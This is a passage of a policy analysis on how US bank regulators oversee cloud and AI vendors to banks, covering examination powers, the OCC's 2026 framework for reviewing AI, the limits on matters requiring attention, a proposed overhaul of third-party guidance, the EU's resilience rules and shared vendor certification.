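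This power covers only the services a company performs for banks, not the whole of a cloud or AI business. The Act lists old-fashioned services, such as sorting checks, preparing statements and other clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical "or similar" functions. A cloud provider that runs a bank's account records easily fits that description. A foundation model that writes replies to customers arguably does too, but its developer may respond that it serves the software vendor and has no dealings with the bank. The agencies could argue that the Act extends to subcontractors, because it covers work done for a bank "by contract or otherwise".

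Even a thorough examination would not end banks' dependence on a few suppliers. Examiners can criticize a supplier's backup arrangements, but the Act does not let them cap the number of banks a supplier serves or require banks to spread their business. An examination could make a failure that affects many banks less likely or shorter. That may be the best anyone can do where only a few companies can supply the service.

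The agencies also do not examine every supplier. *Risk-Based Supervision*, a page archived in 2013 from their joint handbook on information technology, described how they selected companies for joint examination according to risk. Its examples included core processors, internet banking providers and companies that store data. The list was open-ended, so the agencies could add cloud and AI companies without a change in the law.

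The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2019 that Federal Reserve examiners had visited an Amazon office in Virginia that April to review the company's cloud business. No comparable examination of a foundation model developer is publicly known, but that is only weak evidence that none has taken place, because the agencies treat examination reports as confidential.

Credit unions have less protection than banks because the NCUA, which supervises them, lacks the other agencies' power to examine technology suppliers. In a May 2025 report on AI in financial services, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, again asked lawmakers to consider granting the NCUA that power.

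### The OCC's request for information

In November 2025 the OCC asked for public comment on community banks' dealings with core providers and other essential suppliers, including those that provide cloud processing, cloud storage and artificial intelligence. It also reminded suppliers that it could examine some of their work. The request grew out of an earlier one on digital technology. Some respondents to that earlier request said that relying on the largest core providers weakened banks' bargaining power and made it hard to connect new technology.

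Community banks' complaints to the OCC show how a bank that depends on a core provider can come to depend on that provider's choice of AI. The banks said that some providers restrict the use of unaffiliated companies, charge banks for access to their own data or bundle in services that the banks do not want. A bank with such a provider may have to take whatever AI it offers, or wait. Almost all the banks the OCC consulted doubted that their providers would supply what they needed in time, particularly for digital currencies and AI. Some described good relationships with providers that let outside products connect freely.

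Leaving a vendor is expensive. PYMNTS's *Community Banks’ Biggest Third-Party Risk Is the Vendor They Can’t Replace* (2026) cites the fees for moving a bank's records to another system, and argues that an exit strategy is of little use if the bank cannot carry it out.

The OCC floated a registry, partly open to community banks, where suppliers would keep details of their services and contract terms up to date. It also floated letting a bank see a supplier's examination report before signing a contract. The OCC asked, too, about a public database of banks' experiences and a certificate for suppliers with fair contract terms. The registry is the most promising remedy for concentration, provided that suppliers also have to name their subcontractors. Otherwise it would not show when many AI vendors rely on the same model.

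Industry replies favored more help from regulators and less paperwork. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA offers recommendations for improving third-party supervision* (2026) reports that the American Bankers Association urged the agencies to examine a wider range of suppliers and support common standards for due diligence. It also wanted core providers to let banks export their data securely and connect to other systems. Independent Banker's *ICBA shares feedback on core providers with OCC* reports that the community bankers' association blamed slow modernization on vendor concentration, conversion costs and uncertainty about supervision, not on its members' unwillingness to innovate. The association considered general guidance mostly appropriate but objected to examiners applying it inconsistently or too rigidly.

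According to Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026), the FDIC is working with trade groups on a body to certify vendors, and common standards would spare banks from asking the same supplier the same questions. The standards may not reduce banks' dependence on a few suppliers, and could increase it if only a few can afford certification.

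### The September 2026 statement

On September 11, 2026, the same day as the 2026 proposal, the agencies and the NCUA issued a separate statement on core providers, which the OCC lists as "Risk-Based Supervision of Certain Services Provided by Core Providers to Community Banking Organizations". Campbell (2026), in *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*, describes it as a plan for more oversight of companies that sometimes tell banks little and can disrupt the banks' due diligence. Campbell calls it a proposed rule, but an interagency statement does not have the force of a rule. It can explain how the agencies will use their existing powers but cannot extend those powers.

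The title is also narrower than the OCC's request ten months earlier, which covered cloud and AI companies as suppliers separate from the core providers. The statement could cover an AI feature that a core provider builds into its own platform, but it does not appear to cover a company that only rents out computing power or trains models, even though a core provider may depend on both kinds of company.

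### Direct oversight in the European Union

The European Union has gone further with its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. Banks and other financial companies must keep a register of their technology contracts, including the subcontractors behind important services, and give it to their regulators. European authorities use the registers to decide which suppliers are critical to the financial system, based partly on how hard each would be to replace. The first list, published in November 2025, has 19 companies, including the European businesses of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

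A lead overseer can demand information from a company on the list, inspect it and recommend changes. It can impose daily penalties if the company fails to cooperate with its inquiries. The recommendations are not binding, but a company that rejects one has to explain why. As a last resort, national regulators can make banks suspend or end their use of the service, though this may be hard to do when much of the banking system runs on that cloud provider.

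Europe's main advantage over the American system is therefore the register. US regulators have a comparable right to examine suppliers but no similar record of who depends on whom, so they may learn that many banks share a subcontractor only when it fails. European oversight still allows many banks to rely on the same supplier, and the 2025 list included no company whose main business is developing foundation models.

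## Examination, the proposed replacement and the industry's response

If the bank with the website assistant is a national bank, its examiners come from the OCC. In December 2026 they still work from the 2023 guidance, but the OCC has since given them a framework for looking at AI, and a new rule sets how serious a problem must be before they can formally criticize the bank.

### How the OCC examines AI

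The framework came with the OCC's November 4 bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026). Federal agencies have used "Super Intelligence" (SI) to mean AI in general, including ordinary chatbots, since an executive order of September 2026.

Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework creates no enforceable standards and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Banks will still study it, and Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) tells the firm's clients that the framework gives them insight into what examiners may consider.

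The main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, with technical sophistication mattering less. The OCC gives the example of a simple rule-based program that can start transactions, which could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. By the same reasoning, the assistant would deserve closer attention once it could block cards, even if the model behind it stayed the same.

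The OCC groups sixteen components of control under six headings, which it calls pillars. The examples for the assistant in this table are illustrations and do not come from the OCC.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | What they might look at for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The actions the system may take | The bank's statement of permitted use |
| Risk | The consequences if an output or action is unfit for its purpose | The cost to customers of a wrong deadline for disputing a charge |
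| Control | Ways to prevent unauthorized or unsafe actions | The data the assistant can reach |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who answers for it | The latest error rate and the manager who received it |
| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and keeps working | The trial in which the bank switched the assistant off |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | Test results since the last model update |

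The OCC places third-party and vendor risk, one of the sixteen components, under assurance, alongside testing, documentation and internal audit. That placement suggests that examiners will want evidence of how a purchased product runs now, which documents from the year of purchase cannot provide.

Suppliers also come up under other headings. In Morrison Foerster's summary, a bank assessing a system's risk may consider where the system came from and what it depends on. The bank may review privacy again when the model or its provider changes. It may also adapt its validation to products that rely on another company's model or are continuously updated. Monitoring may cover average performance and also rare events that could cause material harm.

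The OCC distinguishes a "human in the loop", who approves outputs before anyone uses them, from a "human on the loop", who watches the system and can step in. Having staff approve thousands of replies a day would defeat the purpose of the assistant, so the bank would probably choose the second. Examiners could then ask whether the person watching has the authority and the practical means to stop the system.

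Examiners should not treat SI as a separate category of risk. A wrong answer about fees is a compliance risk and an outage is an operational one, as they would be with older software. This leaves each problem with people who understand it, but one bad model update can cause wrong answers, a security weakness and a rise in complaints, and three teams may each record a minor incident. The OCC hopes the framework will help examiners trace such connections, but it does not ask a bank to add up its SI risk.

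### When examiners can demand a correction

A Matter Requiring Attention (MRA) is a formal criticism that a supervisor expects a bank to correct. The OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a final rule of August 27, restricts the grounds for issuing one.

The rule first defines an unsafe or unsound practice, the basis for much of the agencies' enforcement. Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026) explains that the practice must be contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also be likely, if it continues, to materially harm the bank's financial condition or present a material risk of loss to the Deposit Insurance Fund, which protects depositors when banks fail. A practice that has already caused harm can also qualify. The definition took effect on November 2.

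The test for an MRA is similar, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). An MRA requires material harm to the bank's finances, a risk of such harm, or a violation of banking law. Below that threshold, examiners can still suggest improvements, which the bank can decline.

For the assistant, the financial test is almost impossible to meet. Suppose the bank has $4 billion in capital. The 40,000 wrong answers in the earlier example would cost $1.2 million in refunds, or 0.03% of capital. But if the bank also uses a model to score loan applicants, lends $5 billion based on those scores, and losses run two percentage points above the forecast, the extra cost is $100 million, or 2.5% of capital. Examiners could make a serious case for an MRA about weak testing of the loan model before any of those losses appeared.

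Examiners would need a violation of law to issue an MRA about the assistant. If they found in March that nobody at the bank tested it after updates, they could recommend testing but probably could not require it. If the assistant misled customers in June about their right to dispute a charge, that might be a deceptive practice, and an MRA would become possible, but only after customers had received the wrong answers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, rather than these examiners, might have to find the violation, because a 2010 law made it the main examiner of banks with more than $10 billion in assets for most federal consumer financial laws.

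The OCC (2026) has separately proposed to allow MRAs only for "substantive" violations, meaning those whose nature, duration, frequency or severity could meaningfully affect the bank or its customers. Because that test includes customers, 40,000 wrong answers could meet it even though the refunds would barely affect the bank's finances. One wrong answer that the bank quickly corrected would probably be a "technical" violation.

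Banks that the Federal Reserve supervises face much the same limits. Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026) notes that the Fed did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance. The Fed could therefore change its approach more easily than the OCC and FDIC, which would need a new rule.

One sensible argument for a high threshold is that a bank that has to answer dozens of formal criticisms about its paperwork has less time for the few problems that could make it fail. But the rule judges how serious a problem is by its effect on the bank's finances, which works badly for a product whose mistakes mainly harm customers.

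The rule has also drawn objections in Congress on security grounds. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap the policies that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism, warning that they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks. The objection has some merit because the damage from a security weakness is hard to estimate before an attack. Examiners can issue an MRA before an attack if there is a risk of material harm, but they would still have to explain how one vendor's poor access controls could damage the finances of a $40 billion bank, and the bank could dispute every step of that explanation.

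### What the 2026 proposal would change

The 2026 proposal would bring the guidance on third parties closer to the new rule. When the agencies published the proposal, they promised to move away from "overly broad, process-driven approaches". Morrison Foerster describes a shift toward material financial risks and violations of law, the two grounds for an MRA. Several of the main changes the firm lists would affect how banks manage AI vendors, though none is specific to AI.

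| Subject | 2023 guidance | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Five stages, from planning to termination | Four components: assessing risks, overseeing them, deciding which to accept, and governance |
| Closest attention | Higher-risk activities, including critical activities | Higher-risk relationships, defined by possible legal or financial harm |
| Inventory | A complete inventory supports sound risk management | An inventory "may be useful", and a bank may decide not to keep an extensive one for limited risks |
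| Bank's own assessment | Each bank decides which activities are critical | Examiners also give consideration to the bank's "reasonable judgment" about risk |

The move from five stages to four components would matter less than it appears to, because a bank would still have to choose a vendor, sign a contract and eventually end the relationship. But it would lose the detailed list of subjects to cover in the contract, which some banks show to reluctant suppliers.

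The agencies would also be more lenient about missing information. They recognize that a young company may lack a long record, refuse visits or not be free to share what a bank requests. The bank may decide that other factors make up for these gaps. The assistant's test on 500 questions is a good example of such a factor, but a long list of the vendor's other customers would be a poor one because those banks may have asked the vendor no more questions than this one did.

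Deference to a bank's reasonable judgment would make its written reasons more important. If two banks rated the same assistant as low-risk, examiners could accept the rating from a bank that had recorded its test results, the limits on the assistant's use and the date of the next review, even if they would have chosen a higher rating themselves. They would have little reason to defer to a bank that had only ticked "low" on a form. The agencies add that departing from the guidance should not by itself be a basis for supervisory action, and that they do not expect a bank to remove all third-party risk.

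The optional inventory is the change most likely to cause trouble with AI. The agencies' examples of limited risk are administrative and clerical tasks, professional services such as legal advice and auditing, and office services such as physical security. Those descriptions made sense when people did the work without AI. A bank could now consider a call transcription service and a law firm too minor to list, even though the service may use AI that sends customers' account details to a model developer the bank has never heard of, and the law firm may put the bank's documents into a similar tool.

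OCC examiners may also expect more. According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the November framework, a complete inventory may support a bank's governance of SI, and internal reports may cover concentrations. A bank that took full advantage of the proposal could struggle to produce either the inventory or the reports. It would do better to keep an inventory with at least one line per vendor, naming any AI model and cloud provider behind the product. Entries for office suppliers would take little work, and the inventory would preserve the bank's only means of noticing that several products depend on the same developer.

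The proposal also covers credit unions. The NCUA plans to rescind its existing guidance too, and Newsroom America reports that the agency will review and update related guidance itself.

### The assistant under both texts

Under the 2023 guidance, the assistant could support a critical activity because of its effect on customers. The proposal would drop effect on customers as a test. A relationship would be higher-risk if its disruption could cause a "non-trivial" violation of law or materially harm the bank's financial condition. Another factor in the definition is whether there is a material likelihood of the disruption.

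If the assistant stops working, customers telephone instead and wait longer. The bank breaks no law and loses very little money, so the relationship falls outside the higher-risk category. That seems right for a service the bank could manage without for a week.

The assistant could also keep running but give wrong answers. Federal rules generally allow customers 60 days after the bank sends a statement to report an error in an electronic payment. If a model update caused the assistant to tell customers they had 90 days, a customer who reported an error on day 75 might already have lost the right to make the bank investigate it. The vendor's monthly report would still show perfect availability.

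Whether this is a "disruption" depends on how the agencies read the word. If it means an interruption, as it ordinarily does, the assistant would not be higher-risk however many customers it misled. A broader reading would include any failure to do the job properly. The assistant could then count as higher-risk under the legal part of the definition, because misleading customers about their rights might be a deceptive practice, and a mistake repeated thousands of times would be hard to call trivial.

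The broader reading fits the proposal's purpose better. Morrison Foerster reports that banks would focus on the magnitude and likelihood of the harm a relationship could cause, and a customer who relies on a wrong deadline is harmed even if the website stays up. But a bank that wanted to save money could choose the narrower reading in good faith, and examiners would have to decide whether its judgment was reasonable.

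The existing texts avoid this difficulty. The 2023 guidance refers to a third party that fails "to meet expectations", which covers a service that gives bad answers as well as one that stops responding. The OCC's November framework also covers the consequences of an output that is not fit for purpose. If the final version of the proposal keeps the narrow sense of "disrupted", OCC examiners could treat the assistant as a high-consequence use of SI while the bank correctly classed the vendor as lower-risk. The agencies could prevent that by defining disruption to include a service that keeps running but performs badly.

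Even that correction would leave out some harm. An assistant that is rude, confusing or useless to people with limited English may break no law and cost the bank almost nothing. A bank can count this as a significant effect on customers under the 2023 guidance, but under the proposal it would have to decide for itself that the problem deserved close attention.

### What the industry wants

Banks' trade groups have generally asked for clearer guidance and for examiners to apply it more evenly. In an October letter, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025) asked for the 2011 guidance on model risk to be clarified because it thought this would reduce barriers to AI. The agencies replaced that guidance six months later but left generative AI out of the new version.

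In a May 2026 report on third-party risk, the Consumer Bankers Association and three other groups called the 2023 guidance a strong foundation but complained that examiners applied it inconsistently. For example, two banks could buy the same assistant, and examiners might demand documents about the model developer from only one of them. The proposal partly addresses this complaint, because shorter guidance gives examiners fewer items to turn into a checklist. But it could also make the inconsistency worse, since examiners may disagree about which judgments are reasonable and will have less text to resolve their disagreements.

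When the Consumer Bankers Association announced the report, it added to the groups' case for real-time monitoring by saying that AI models may behave differently in different settings. The groups want supervisors to concentrate on material risks, continuous monitoring and resilience, and worry less about whether the bank's documents were complete on the first day.

Their emphasis on material risk could undermine their emphasis on monitoring. If "material" means material to the bank's finances, the assistant is among the first products to be excluded, and the bank may stop paying someone to monitor it. Continuous monitoring would improve on the old paperwork only if banks also applied it to products that can hurt customers at little cost to the bank.

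Shorter guidance may not make the work easier. Examiners will still ask about generative AI, as the American Banker opinion article on model risk warned, and the developer's model will be just as hard to understand. The OCC maintains that existing risk categories are adequate if examiners know what to look for, but a small bank may learn what those categories mean for AI only when an examiner disagrees with its interpretation.

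### Sharing the work

To help banks avoid repeating each other's checks, the proposal would recognize joint ventures and consortiums that manage third-party risk together, standard-setting organizations, and assessments by consultants, auditors or law firms. The 2023 guidance already let banks negotiate jointly, but Morrison Foerster regards the wider list as new. The firm traces the idea of a standard-setting organization to 2023 remarks by Travis Hill, then a member of the FDIC's board.

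The FDIC's planned certifying body is provisionally named the Banking Innovation Standards Development Organization (BISDO). Clark Hill reports that it would be independent and that the FDIC is working on it with groups including the American Bankers Association, the ICBA and the Financial Technology Association. Banks and their vendors would therefore both help shape the standards.

A draft plan, *Banking Innovation Standards Development Organization* (2026), proposes to certify the parts of an assessment that many banks can reuse and leave each bank to make the judgments specific to it. The scheme could cover old and new suppliers, back-office services, customer-facing products and specific models. Its designers expect banks to use the results for initial screening and spend the time saved on their own analysis and decisions about residual risk.

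Certification could save banks time. In a hypothetical case, 100 banks each spend 120 hours checking the same AI vendor, for a total of 12,000 hours. If a certifier instead spent 1,000 hours on the common questions and each bank spent 30 hours on questions specific to it, the total would be 4,000. The certifier might also get answers that no single bank could, because a vendor that ignores one small customer has more reason to cooperate when 100 are waiting for the result.

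For the assistant, a certifier could check the vendor's security, finances, subcontractors' names and procedure for testing new models, but not whether the assistant quotes this bank's fees correctly. A certificate would also go out of date faster than one for conventional software, so it should name the model version the certifier examined and lapse, at least in part, when the vendor changes the model. Otherwise a bank could rely on a valid certificate for a model it no longer uses.

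Companies that already run shared services want to know how much banks may rely on those services. Targeted News Service reported on December 4, 2026, that CanDeal Innovations had sent federal agencies a comment letter urging them to clarify the use of shared utilities in third-party oversight. Relying on a shared service saves a bank little if its examiners expect it to repeat the certifier's work.

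Examiners should still expect some checking of the certificate itself. When 100 banks assess a vendor separately, a few may find a weakness that the others missed. If they all rely on one assessment and the certifier misses the weakness, all 100 are exposed to it.
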